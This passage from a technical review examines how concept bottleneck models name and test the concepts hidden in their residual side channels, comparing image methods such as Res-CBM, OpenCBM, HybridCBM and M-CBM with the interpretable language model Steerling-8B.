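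Their intervention curves average over images and random choices of concepts, so they can rise steadily even if some corrections make predictions worse. Verghese and colleagues found such partial harm in hybrid CBMs trained with L_int, whose side channels stayed fixed. Updating the side channel might reduce it. In their theoretical example, the side channel is 0 if the predicted concept agrees with a missing one and 1 if they differ, so correcting the predicted concept should flip it. A covariance matrix specific to each photograph could produce that flip. The covariance would need to be positive when the missing concept is absent, because the side channel then equals the predicted concept, and negative when it is present, because the two are then opposite. A single matrix for the whole dataset could not do this, because the covariance would have the same sign for every photograph. Nobody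 has measured partial harm in a Res-SCBM.

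## Finding and naming the missing concepts

Suppose a residual unit in a hybrid CBM tracks the wedge-shaped tail that distinguishes ravens from crows. The unit makes the model more accurate, but a birdwatcher sees only a number, such as 0.7, and can't tell whether it is wrong. If someone worked out what the unit tracks, the developer could add "wedge-shaped tail" to the concept list, and the birdwatcher could then read and correct the model's value for it.

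Marcou and colleagues leave this problem to future work, though they suggest that the covariances between residuals and named concepts might help. Most methods that attempt it rely on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on over 400 million image–text pairs. CLIP turns a photograph or a phrase into a list of numbers called an embedding, and gives matching photographs and phrases similar embeddings. A developer can therefore score how well any phrase matches any photograph by taking the inner product of their embeddings, without concept labels. The developer can also compare an unnamed vector in the same space with the embeddings of words.

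### Turning residual vectors into words

The incremental residual CBM (Res-CBM) of Shang and colleagues works with CLIP embeddings as follows:

1. Build two word lists. The candidate bank holds the nouns and adjectives from a large collection of annotated everyday scenes. The base bank, a subset of it, combines general concepts with words that a public knowledge graph links to the class names.
2. Score every image on the base words and fit a linear classifier to the scores.
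3. Add a few unnamed vectors, starting from random values, and train them with a classifier of their own to fix the remaining errors, using the two passes per batch described earlier.
4. Remove one unnamed vector and add a "discovered" vector to the base bank. It starts at the average of the base words' embeddings, plus noise. Train it to reduce the label error while a penalty pulls it towards the candidate words.
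5. Repeat until no unnamed vectors are left. The closest candidate word gives each discovered vector its name.

The penalty in step 4 is

L_sim = 1 − (average cosine similarity between the vector and its M closest candidate words)

Shang and colleagues set M to 5 and gave the penalty a weight of 0.1. Accuracy was worse with a much lower weight, which left the vectors far from every word, and with a much higher one, which made them settle on words too early. When the researchers attached unnamed vectors to a different CBM on CIFAR-10, the benefit levelled off at about 15 vectors.

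The word this procedure assigns to a discovered vector may not describe what the removed vector encoded, because the discovered vector doesn't start from the one it replaces. The finished model also uses the trained vector, and the paper describes no step that swaps in the word's own embedding.

### Accuracy before and after

Shang and colleagues used seven datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet, Food-101, Flower-102, CUB and LAD, which has separate sets of animals, electronics, fruits, hairstyles and vehicles. They published accuracy before and after discovery for CUB and the five parts of LAD. The last column of the table, calculated for this report, shows how much of the accuracy gap to an ordinary linear classifier on the CLIP embeddings the new concepts closed.

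| Dataset | Base words only | After discovery | Ordinary classifier | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 79.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 70% |
| Electronics | 77.1% | 80.5% | 86.6% | 35% |
| Fruits | 43.6% | 66.2% | 73.9% | 75% |
| Hairstyles | 14.3% | 38.6% | 49.2% | 70% |
| Vehicles | 75.5% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 67% |
| Birds (CUB) | 59.9% | 62.4% | 72.1% | 21% |

Res-CBM was more accurate than a CBM trained on the dataset's own concept labels on all five LAD sets, but less accurate on birds (62.4% against 65.1%). Shang and colleagues think common words don't easily express the subtle differences between similar species, and suggest using a specialised bank of candidate concepts for such tasks.

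They also propose a measure of accuracy per concept, called concept utilization efficiency:

CUE = 10,000 × accuracy / (number of concepts × average letters per concept)

On CIFAR-10, Res-CBM used 237 base words and 10 discovered ones, averaging seven letters each, and reached 88.0% accuracy. Its CUE is 10,000 × 0.880 / (247 × 7) = 5.09. LaBo, a CBM that uses phrases written by a language model, reached 84.9% with 100 phrases of about 27 letters each, for a CUE of 3.14. But a post-hoc CBM with 175 concepts had a CUE of 5.11, slightly higher than Res-CBM's, with only 80.4% accuracy. CUE rewards short lists and short words, and it doesn't measure whether the words are correct.

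Two of the discovered words were "nectar", which helped separate honeybees from dragonflies, and "rough", which separated hawthorns from peaches. Few photographs show nectar, and Shang and colleagues explain the word by noting that honeybees gather it from flowers, so the vector may respond to flowers instead. In that case, a dragonfly on a flower would get a high "nectar" score, and a user would have trouble deciding whether to correct it.

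### Searching text for what is missing

Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, let the user choose the concepts after training. Their model, OpenCBM, trains an image network and its classifier while pulling each photograph's features towards the average CLIP embedding of its class. Each bird species c then has a weight vector v_c in roughly the same space as CLIP's text embeddings. For any list of phrases with embeddings t₁, …, t_k, the method finds the weighted sum closest to v_c. What is left over stands for the missing concepts:

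R_c = v_c − Σ_i α_ci t_i

The search for missing concepts picks the phrase whose embedding aligns best with R_c, in either direction, subtracts the projection onto that embedding, and repeats with the remainder until it is small. Suppose the remainder is (3, 1), and the bank contains "yellow breast" at (1, 0) and "tree" at (0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity is 0.95 for "yellow breast" and 0.82 for "tree", so the search adds "yellow breast" and subtracts 3 × (1, 0), leaving (0, 1). "Tree" is now closest, with a similarity of 0.8, so the search adds it without checking whether the network responds to trees.

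For the yellow-breasted chat, a songbird, Tan and colleagues started from a list of concepts generated by a language model, then searched two banks of phrases. The first few results included "tree" from one bank and "melodious song" from the other. A photograph can't show a song, and a tree is part of the background. Tan and colleagues suggest that the search turns to more diverse concepts when the visual phrases don't fit the classifier closely enough, and that such results might inspire experts. A simpler explanation is that captions often mention songbirds, songs and trees together, so CLIP places them near each other.

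OpenCBM reached 83.3% accuracy on CUB with the unnamed remainder included, compared with 79.9% for the same kind of network trained without CLIP. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt the classifier from named phrases only, drawn at random from LaBo's list of about 10,000, it reached 44.1% with 5% of the phrases, 80.3% with 10% and 82.9% with 20%. In another example, accuracy on the yellow-breasted chat rose from 50% to 94.4% when the list grew from three phrases per species to five. Both results come from adding phrases from an existing list. Tan and colleagues illustrate the search for missing concepts with examples only and report no accuracy for the phrases they found.

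### Why the closest word may be wrong

Every vector has a closest word in a bank, even if that word is far away. Res-CBM's bank contains only single nouns and adjectives, so it has no entry for "wedge-shaped tail". A vector that tracked this feature would get a name such as "tail" or "feather", and a birdwatcher who saw "tail: 0.1" for a crow would reasonably correct it to 1, even though a crow's tail isn't wedge-shaped.

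The penalty L_sim adds a further error because it averages the vector's similarity to five words. This average is highest at the centre of the five, so the penalty pulls the vector towards a point between them, where it may not closely match any of them. With two words 40 degrees apart, for example, the best position would be 20 degrees from both.

Good accuracy doesn't show that the words are right either. If there are at least as many concept vectors as numbers in the image embedding, the concept scores generally contain everything in the embedding, and a linear classifier can recover it whatever the words mean. Shang and colleagues make this argument themselves and recommend using far fewer concepts than that. OpenCBM's larger phrase lists are near or above the limit, since its CLIP embeddings have 1,024 numbers and 10% of LaBo's list is about 1,000 phrases. Much of the jump from 44.1%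 to 80.3% may therefore come from the number of phrases rather than their meaning.

### Why one dimension may hold several concepts

Naming a unit assumes it has one meaning. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Ordinary training does not push residual units to meet this definition.

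Suppose a bird's label depends on two missing concepts, size s and tail shape t, through the score 4s + 2t. A model could store s in one unit and t in another. It could also store r₁ = s + t and r₂ = s − t and compute 3r₁ + r₂, which gives the same score. The two models are equally accurate, but neither unit in the second has a correct one-word name. Someone looking at the photographs with the highest r₁ would see large birds with wedge-shaped tails and might call the unit "large". A user who then corrected "large" would also change the model's estimate of the tail.

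A network may also encode more concepts than it has units, so some concepts must share units. The earlier transfer test on CEMs is consistent with such sharing, since the bottleneck as a whole contained information about unlisted bird concepts.

Sparse autoencoders are the usual remedy. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations a as a list of mostly zero values h, from which it can rebuild a:

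loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ · ‖h‖₁

Here â is the rebuilt version, and the second term penalises the total size of the values in h. This penalty favours the first of the two models above when the concepts are rarely present together. For a bird that is large but has an ordinary tail, the first model needs one active unit and the second needs two.

A unit need not correspond to a single concept. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of data points and compare it with the set of inputs that activate a unit. They show that one unit can cover parts of several concepts and that one concept can be spread over several units. The unit that best detects "large" may therefore match a different concept better.

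### Translating vectors into phrases

To avoid the limits of a fixed bank, *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models* (Liu, Zhang and Gu, 2025) uses a trained language model to name the learned concepts. Its HybridCBM has a static bank of phrases from GPT-3.5 and a dynamic bank of learned vectors, by default in equal numbers. After training, a translator with the GPT-2 architecture turns each learned vector into a phrase. The translator learned to reconstruct phrases and captions from their CLIP embeddings, using about 1.7 million phrases and 567,000 image–caption pairs.

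A vector trained only to help classification may lie far from any CLIP embedding of a real phrase, so the training loss has three extra terms. The discriminability term pulls each vector towards images of its own class and away from the others. The orthogonality term discourages duplicates. The alignment term makes the learned vectors as a group resemble the embeddings of the static phrases.

Liu and colleagues then gave GPT-4o, which accepts images, one photograph of each bird species and five of the model's concepts for that species, and asked which concepts were related to the photograph. The table shows the effect of the extra terms on CUB, with ten concepts per species.

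| | Accuracy | Concepts related to the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors, label error only | 84.60% | 0.05% |
| Learned vectors, all three extra terms | 84.54% | 46.2% |
| Static phrases from GPT-3.5 | – | 48.5% |

In this model, accuracy was practically the same whether almost none of the concept names fit the photographs or almost half did, so accuracy doesn't indicate how well the names fit.

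The 46.2% also reflects a lenient standard, because GPT-4o was instructed to accept a concept with "any form of relationship" to the image. In the prompt's sample exchange, "most abundant albatross species" counts as a match, although no photograph can show how common a species is. One of the two main learned concepts for a Laysan albatross was "lays 4-6 white eggs", which is not visible in the photograph and is also false, since albatrosses lay a single egg. Liu and colleagues acknowledge GPT-4o's limitations and stress the comparison with the static phrases, which did only slightly better.

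The discriminability term also pulls each vector towards the embedding of its class name. In the final model, the learned vectors had an average similarity of 39.8% to their class names, compared with 19.3% for the static phrases. A concept that resembles "Laysan albatross" helps the classifier a great deal but explains little, because it nearly repeats the class name.

Using more learned vectors made the model more accurate but the concept names worse. Across ten datasets, average accuracy rose from 84.3% with only static phrases to 87.1% with only learned vectors. In the supplement to *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models*, the share of bird concepts that GPT-4o accepted fell from 46.2% with an equal mix of phrases and vectors to 39.0% with learned vectors alone. The translator probably works poorly when there are few static phrases to keep the vectors near real text.

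### Treating a name as a hypothesis

HybridCBM and Res-CBM attach a name to a vector and keep the vector. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, discard the original unit and train a new one from the name, on the grounds that the name "is only a hypothesis" about what the unit does. Their mechanistic CBM (M-CBM) replaces the hidden features of an ordinary network, not just a residual, but the steps would suit a residual too:

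1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the network's features and remove units that rarely activate. For birds it had 512 units, of which about eight were active on a typical photograph.
2. Show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate a unit, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Ask for a short name that isn't a class name, and merge names that mean nearly the same thing.
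3. Have GPT-4.1 mark each concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, half of which activate the unit. A grid of 25 strongly activating images serves as a reference.
4. Train a new concept layer on these labels, then a sparse linear classifier on the concept scores.

This produced 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $45 for the bird model.

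With enough concepts, a classifier can use any leaked information, so De Santis and colleagues compare models at the same number of contributing concepts (NCC). For each class score, they multiply every concept's value by its weight and, ignoring signs, count how many of the largest products are needed to reach 95% of the total. NCC is the average of these counts. If the products are 5, 3, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first three add up to 9.5 out of 10, so the count is 3.

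| Accuracy | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM, NCC of 5 | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| M-CBM, average over NCC of 5 to 30 | 74.2% | 75.5% | 73.6% |
| Best earlier CBM tested, NCC of 5 | 69.1% | 64.6% | 62.2% |

When each decision uses about five named concepts, accuracy is three to seven points lower than the original network's. The autoencoder causes only part of the bird model's loss, since rebuilding the features from its units preserved about 98% of the network's accuracy. The rest comes from later steps, including the switch from units to names.

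De Santis and colleagues replaced every bird concept with a random phrase, such as "bird pizza", before GPT-4.1 labelled the images, to test how much the names' meanings contributed to accuracy. The real names gave better accuracy at an NCC of 3 to 5, but random phrases did about as well at 10 or more. High accuracy in a model that uses dozens of concepts per decision is therefore weak evidence that their names are right.

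They ran the same check on VLG-CBM, an earlier method that assigns each concept to particular classes and labels it only on images of those classes. With random words as concepts, it came close to the original network's accuracy using one or two concepts per decision. A concept marked present only on images of ravens is almost a label for ravens, even if its name is a random word.

### Candidates from embeddings and from errors

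Sparse autoencoders can also find sub-concepts in the vectors of a CEM. Hill and colleagues' Concept Splitting method starts with a trained concept such as "contains vegetables". It trains one autoencoder on the concept's vectors from images where the model predicts that the concept is present, and another on the vectors from images where it is absent. Each unit becomes a sub-concept, and each image gets a label for whether it activates that unit. The hierarchical model described earlier then trains on these labels, so it doesn't need names for the sub-concepts. People name a sub-concept afterwards by looking at the images that activate it most. Hill and colleagues later extended the method to find several levels of sub-concepts using labels for only the top level.

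*Concepts from Representations* (2026) applies an autoencoder to CLIP embeddings. A model describes the images that score highest on each direction, and a language model summarises the descriptions into candidate names. The language model then scores the names and keeps those that describe something visible, help tell classes apart and avoid shortcuts such as the background, so it would reject "melodious song". But rejecting a name doesn't change what the direction responds to. If a direction tracks water behind gulls, rejecting "water" may leave a name like "webbed feet", which hides the shortcut from the user.

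A different approach starts from the classes that a model confuses. *Self-Evolving Visual Concept Library using Vision-Language Critics* (Sehgal, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces ESCHER, which starts by classifying images with concepts from a language model. It then finds pairs of classes that the classifier mixes up, for instance because both often rank among its top guesses. It sends the language model each pair, with its current concepts and a record of earlier attempts, and requests new concepts that would separate the two. For ravens and crows, a useful concept would be "wedge-shaped tail". Each concept begins as text, so there is no vector that could be given the wrong name, but the approach can't capture a difference that the language model doesn't suggest or that the image model can't score reliably.

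### Testing whether a name is right

A name is well supported if a detector built from the name alone can replace the unnamed vector without much loss of accuracy, if people agree about which new images show the concept, and if correcting the concept's value improves the prediction. The table summarizes these tests for five methods, with a dash where the paper's experiments don't include the test.

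| Method | Name replaces the vector | Labels on new images | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Res-CBM (Shang and colleagues) | – | – | – |
| OpenCBM (Tan and colleagues) | yes, but with large phrase lists | – | removal of class names |
| HybridCBM (Liu and colleagues) | – | GPT-4o, lenient prompt | – |
| M-CBM (De Santis and colleagues) | yes, with random words as a control | GPT-4.1, compared with crowdworkers | one example |
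| Concept Splitting (Hill and colleagues) | – | user study | yes |

M-CBM has the strongest evidence on replacement, because the random-word control separates the effect of the names from the effect of having many concepts.

Its evidence on labelling is weaker. The new concept layer predicted GPT-4.1's labels on test bird images with a ROC-AUC of 90.0%. De Santis and colleagues note that, because GPT-4.1 also labelled the training images, this shows only that its labels are consistent and learnable. They therefore compared GPT-4.1 with the crowdworkers on 293 CUB attributes, using 25 photographs for each. The two agreed on 65.9% of labels when GPT-4.1 had only the attribute's name, 69.5% when it also had reference images, and 74.0% when it labelled one photograph at a time. The crowdworkers' noisy labels limit the possible agreement, but if the photographs were a random sample, always answering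 "absent" would probably have agreed with the crowdworkers more often than GPT-4.1 did. Newer models would probably label better.

Human evaluation is rarer. Hill and colleagues report a user study in which people found the sub-concepts interpretable. Yeh and colleagues similarly asked students to name shapes in images where the right answer was known.

Corrections are the hardest to test because the experiments described so far copy the true values from the dataset, and a newly discovered concept has no true values there. Tan and colleagues came close to such a test by deleting the direction of each species' name from the classifier. Accuracy fell for about 174 of the 200 species when their own name was deleted, so the classifier does use the text directions, at least for class names. De Santis and colleagues give one case where the model misdiagnosed a skin lesion because it wrongly detected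 "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

Researchers can get around the lack of true values by hiding concepts they already have labels for. Hill and colleagues built PseudoKitchens, a set of computer-generated kitchen scenes with known ingredients, and trained on the coarse labels alone. They report that correcting the discovered sub-concepts improved task accuracy. The incomplete version of CUB hides 90 labelled bird concepts, so it would allow the same experiment on real photographs. If a method recovered a concept from the residual and named it "wing colour", the name would be correct if the concept's values matched the hidden wing colour labels.

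## Known, unknown and residual channels in a language model

The label a language model predicts could be a legal term, a line of computer code or a punctuation mark, so no list of named concepts could be complete for the task. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, which pairs a very long concept list with two kinds of side channel. It is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of 64 blank tokens (words or pieces of words) and fills them in any order.

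Steerling-8B was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens of web text, academic writing, mathematics and code, and then on another 150 billion with a larger share of mathematics and code. No concept list existed for text this varied, so Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million short passages. They clustered the 14 million distinct tags, merged near-duplicates and added a few short lists for tone and similar attributes, which gave 33,732 concepts, such as "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations". A smaller classifier then labelled all 11 billion training passages, and its labels serve as the "true" concept values. A language model rated these labels on new passages from 1 to 5, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present, and the average was 2.94.

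### Three parts that add up to the original

At each position in the text, the network computes a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model turns h directly into one score per possible token. Steerling-8B first splits it:

h = k̂ + û + ε

- **The known part** is k̂ = Σ k_i K_i. Each of the 33,732 labelled concepts has a value k_i between 0 and 1 and a learned vector K_i.
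- **The unknown part** is û = Σ u_j U_j. It has the same form, but its 101,196 concepts have no labels.
- **The residual** is ε = h − k̂ − û, whatever the other two leave over.

The known, unknown and residual parts add up exactly to the hidden state h because the residual is defined as h minus the other two. For example, if h is (2.0, 1.0), the known part is (1.2, 0.3) and the unknown part is (0.5, 0.9), then the residual is (0.3, −0.2). The sum would also be exact if the concept vectors were random, so it is not evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

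The output layer is linear, so each token's score is also the sum of a known, an unknown and a residual part. A token "raven" with output weights (1, 2) scores 2.0 + 2 × 1.0 = 4.0, with 1.8 from the known part, 2.3 from the unknown part and −0.1 from the residual. Unless someone intervenes, the output layer receives h unchanged, as in an ordinary model, so only training can make the prediction depend on the concepts.

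### How each part learns

The labels give the concepts in a passage but not the tokens that express them. The model therefore combines a concept's token-level values k_t into the probability that the concept occurs at least once, 1 − Π(1 − k_t). Values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on three tokens give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.78. Training compares this probability with the passage's label.

The final concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts. The classifier assigned only about eight concepts per passage in one test, so a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would also have a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) provides better evidence, a ROC-AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text.

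To limit leakage, training sometimes replaces the whole known part with a version built from the labels. This resembles RandInt, except that it replaces every concept at once. The replacement probability fell from 100% to 50% during the main training run and to zero during the second. In a small test, letting it reach zero early did not affect language ability, but it weakened the link between concepts and their names. A language model rated how well the words each concept promotes fit its name. The average rating stalled near 2.6 out of 5 when the probability reached zero early, compared with about 3.7 when it stayed at 50%.

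A squared-error loss trains the unknown part to reproduce h minus the label-based known part. A second loss penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts. Like the cross-correlation penalty that Zabounidis and colleagues tested, it detects only linear relationships. The overlap it measures also rose from 1.5 after the second training run to 2.9 after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests.

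The residual has no target of its own. Training randomly drops it, 10% of the time in the main run and 30% later, to keep the model from relying on it too heavily.

### The concept-contribution measure

To estimate how much of a prediction goes through the concept module, Madsen and colleagues compare the sizes of the three contributions to a token's score, ignoring their signs:

concept contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

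In the raven example, this is (1.8 + 2.3) / (1.8 + 2.3 + 0.1) = 98%. Steerling-8B averaged 85.1% on new text after the main training run, 87.6% after the second and 89.3% after instruction tuning.

The measure has a weakness even before the question of what the unknown concepts mean. A model's choice depends on the differences between scores, whereas the measure depends on their sizes:

| Token | Known and unknown parts | Residual | Total score | Concept contribution |
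|---|---|---|---|---|
| raven | 9 | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| crow | 9 | −1 | 8 | 90% |

Here the concepts supply 90% of each score, but only the residual separates the two words. Contributions can also cancel. If the known part adds 5, the unknown part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 1, the net score comes entirely from the residual, but the measure is still 91%.

### Capability compared with ordinary models

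The cleanest comparison is to train the same network with and without the concept module. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) does this at three sizes, for both diffusion and autoregressive models, and reports almost the same average accuracy on five benchmarks either way.

Madsen and colleagues repeated the comparison with more sizes and concluded that the module has a small penalty that stays constant with scale. They extrapolated to reach this conclusion at 8 billion parameters, since Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest concept models in the comparison. The smallest models also distort the trend, because the concept list is the same length at every size. It makes up 89% of all parameters when the rest of the network has about 10 million, and 4% in Steerling-8B.

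The table compares Steerling-8B with similarly sized models released between 2023 and early 2025. The first column averages seven benchmarks, and the second averages six after instruction tuning.

| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | – |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
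| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |

LLaDA, also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, is the closest match to Steerling-8B. It leads by 10 points before instruction tuning and 21 points after. These gaps can't be attributed to the concept module alone. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much training computation, and Madsen and colleagues trace some of Steerling-8B's weak results to a poor training schedule and too little mathematics and code in its training data.

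### Training without the residual

Guide Labs calls the residual a "small correction term" in its software notes. If that is right, a model should work well without it. Madsen and colleagues tested this by training a small model with and without the residual. They give the model's size as 1 billion parameters in one place and 1.5 billion in another, and its training data as both 30 billion and 20 billion tokens. Both token counts are roughly a fiftieth of Steerling-8B's training data.

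Without the residual, concept contribution is always 100%, because only concepts remain in the formula. But the model performed clearly worse, with higher validation loss throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four continuations, its accuracy levelled off near 31%, compared with 36% for the model that kept the residual. Random guessing would score 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over chance. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because they didn't know how this drop in performance would compound in a larger model.

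By contrast, removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks in Guide Labs' tests. This is a different test, because the model's training had included running without the residual, and the model had already learned from the full hidden state. Multiple-choice benchmarks can also miss changes in the text a model writes.

The other result is harder to reconcile. The 2025 design of Ismail and colleagues had no residual and nearly matched ordinary networks. The discrepancy may arise because the later ablation compressed the unknown vectors to only 256 independent directions, which leaves more for a residual to carry. Nobody has published a test of this.

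### Naming the unknown concepts

Naming unknown concepts is more direct in Steerling-8B than in image models, which need a separate image–text model to supply the words, because Steerling-8B's output layer already connects each concept vector to words. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs multiplies an unknown concept's vector by the output weights, lists the tokens whose scores the vector raises most, and names the concept if those tokens share a theme. The named concepts include British spellings, words for "you" in six languages, numbers written as words, typing errors and broken characters.

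Guide Labs then compared the known and unknown concepts using a coherence score computed from the model's representations. Most known concepts scored about 0.35 to 0.45, and most unknown ones about 0.20 to 0.30. A language model given each concept's top tokens and name rated both groups about equally crisp, at 7 to 8 out of 10.

These ratings cover which tokens a concept promotes, not when it activates. A vector that promotes "colour" and "favour" might be active in any British text or only in British legal documents, and its token list would look the same. Because the names come from these tokens, checking the names against them can't distinguish the two cases. A stricter test would use the name to predict which new passages activate the concept.

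### Steering through the concepts

The simplest intervention changes a concept's value k_i just before the output layer, which shifts each token's score by an amount the user can compute in advance. The residual has to stay at its old value, because recomputing it as h − k̂ − û would cancel the edit exactly.

For steering, Madsen and colleagues intervene earlier. They scale the concept's vector to length 1, multiply it by a chosen strength and add it to the hidden state at every blank position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. Later layers process the altered hidden state, so the known part, the unknown part and the residual can all change, whereas the side channel of a hybrid CBM stays fixed.

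A language model scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on its quality. The averages cover 72 random concepts.

| | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, main training only | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt, main training only | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, main training only | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
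| Steering, after second training run | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main run, about a third of the concepts stayed inactive at every steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attributed this to the model's lack of exposure to injected concepts, so the second run included short phases of training with them. Steering then produced the concept more strongly than a prompt had, but the text was still less fluent, and the combined score was no better.

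*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a separate test on 100 concepts, with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371.

Steering away from a concept needs more care. Subtracting the vector for academic publishing lowered the scores of publishing words but raised those of unrelated words that pointed the opposite way, such as "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore lower only the scores that the concept would have raised. All these operations also work with unknown concepts, but the published averages don't separate out those results, so it is unclear how well an unnamed or newly named concept steers the model.

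### What counts as a concept in the 89%

The concept contribution of 89.3% combines labelled and unlabelled concepts. Under the definition used for image models, the unknown part belongs to the side channel along with the residual, because no label fixes what its 101,196 values mean. If the known part supplied 1 unit of a score, the unknown part 8 and the residual 1, the concept contribution would be 90%, but only a tenth of the score would come from concepts named in advance.

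Training also favours a high concept contribution whether or not the unknown concepts are intelligible, because the unknown channel learns to copy whatever the labels don't explain. In one small-scale test, Madsen and colleagues stored the unknown vectors in full instead of compressing them, and concept contribution rose from about 80% to 90%. The gain came from the unknown channel's greater capacity, and the fit between known concepts and their names did not change.

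Madsen and colleagues' definition of an interpretable model has separate requirements for coverage, the share of a prediction that the concepts account for, and interpretation, the accuracy of each concept's description. Concept contribution addresses only coverage. In their example of failed interpretation, a "sports" concept also encodes gender, so its name would be misleading even though its effect on the score would be computed correctly.

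The known concepts have better, though partial, support. When annotators saw only the words most typical of a concept, they judged those words a recognisable concept in 55% of responses. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, and names written by people scored 3.50. These results test the concept list, not what the model stores under each name.

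The published test removed only the residual. Computing the Sidechannel Independence Score with both the residual and the unknown part switched off would give a more direct answer.
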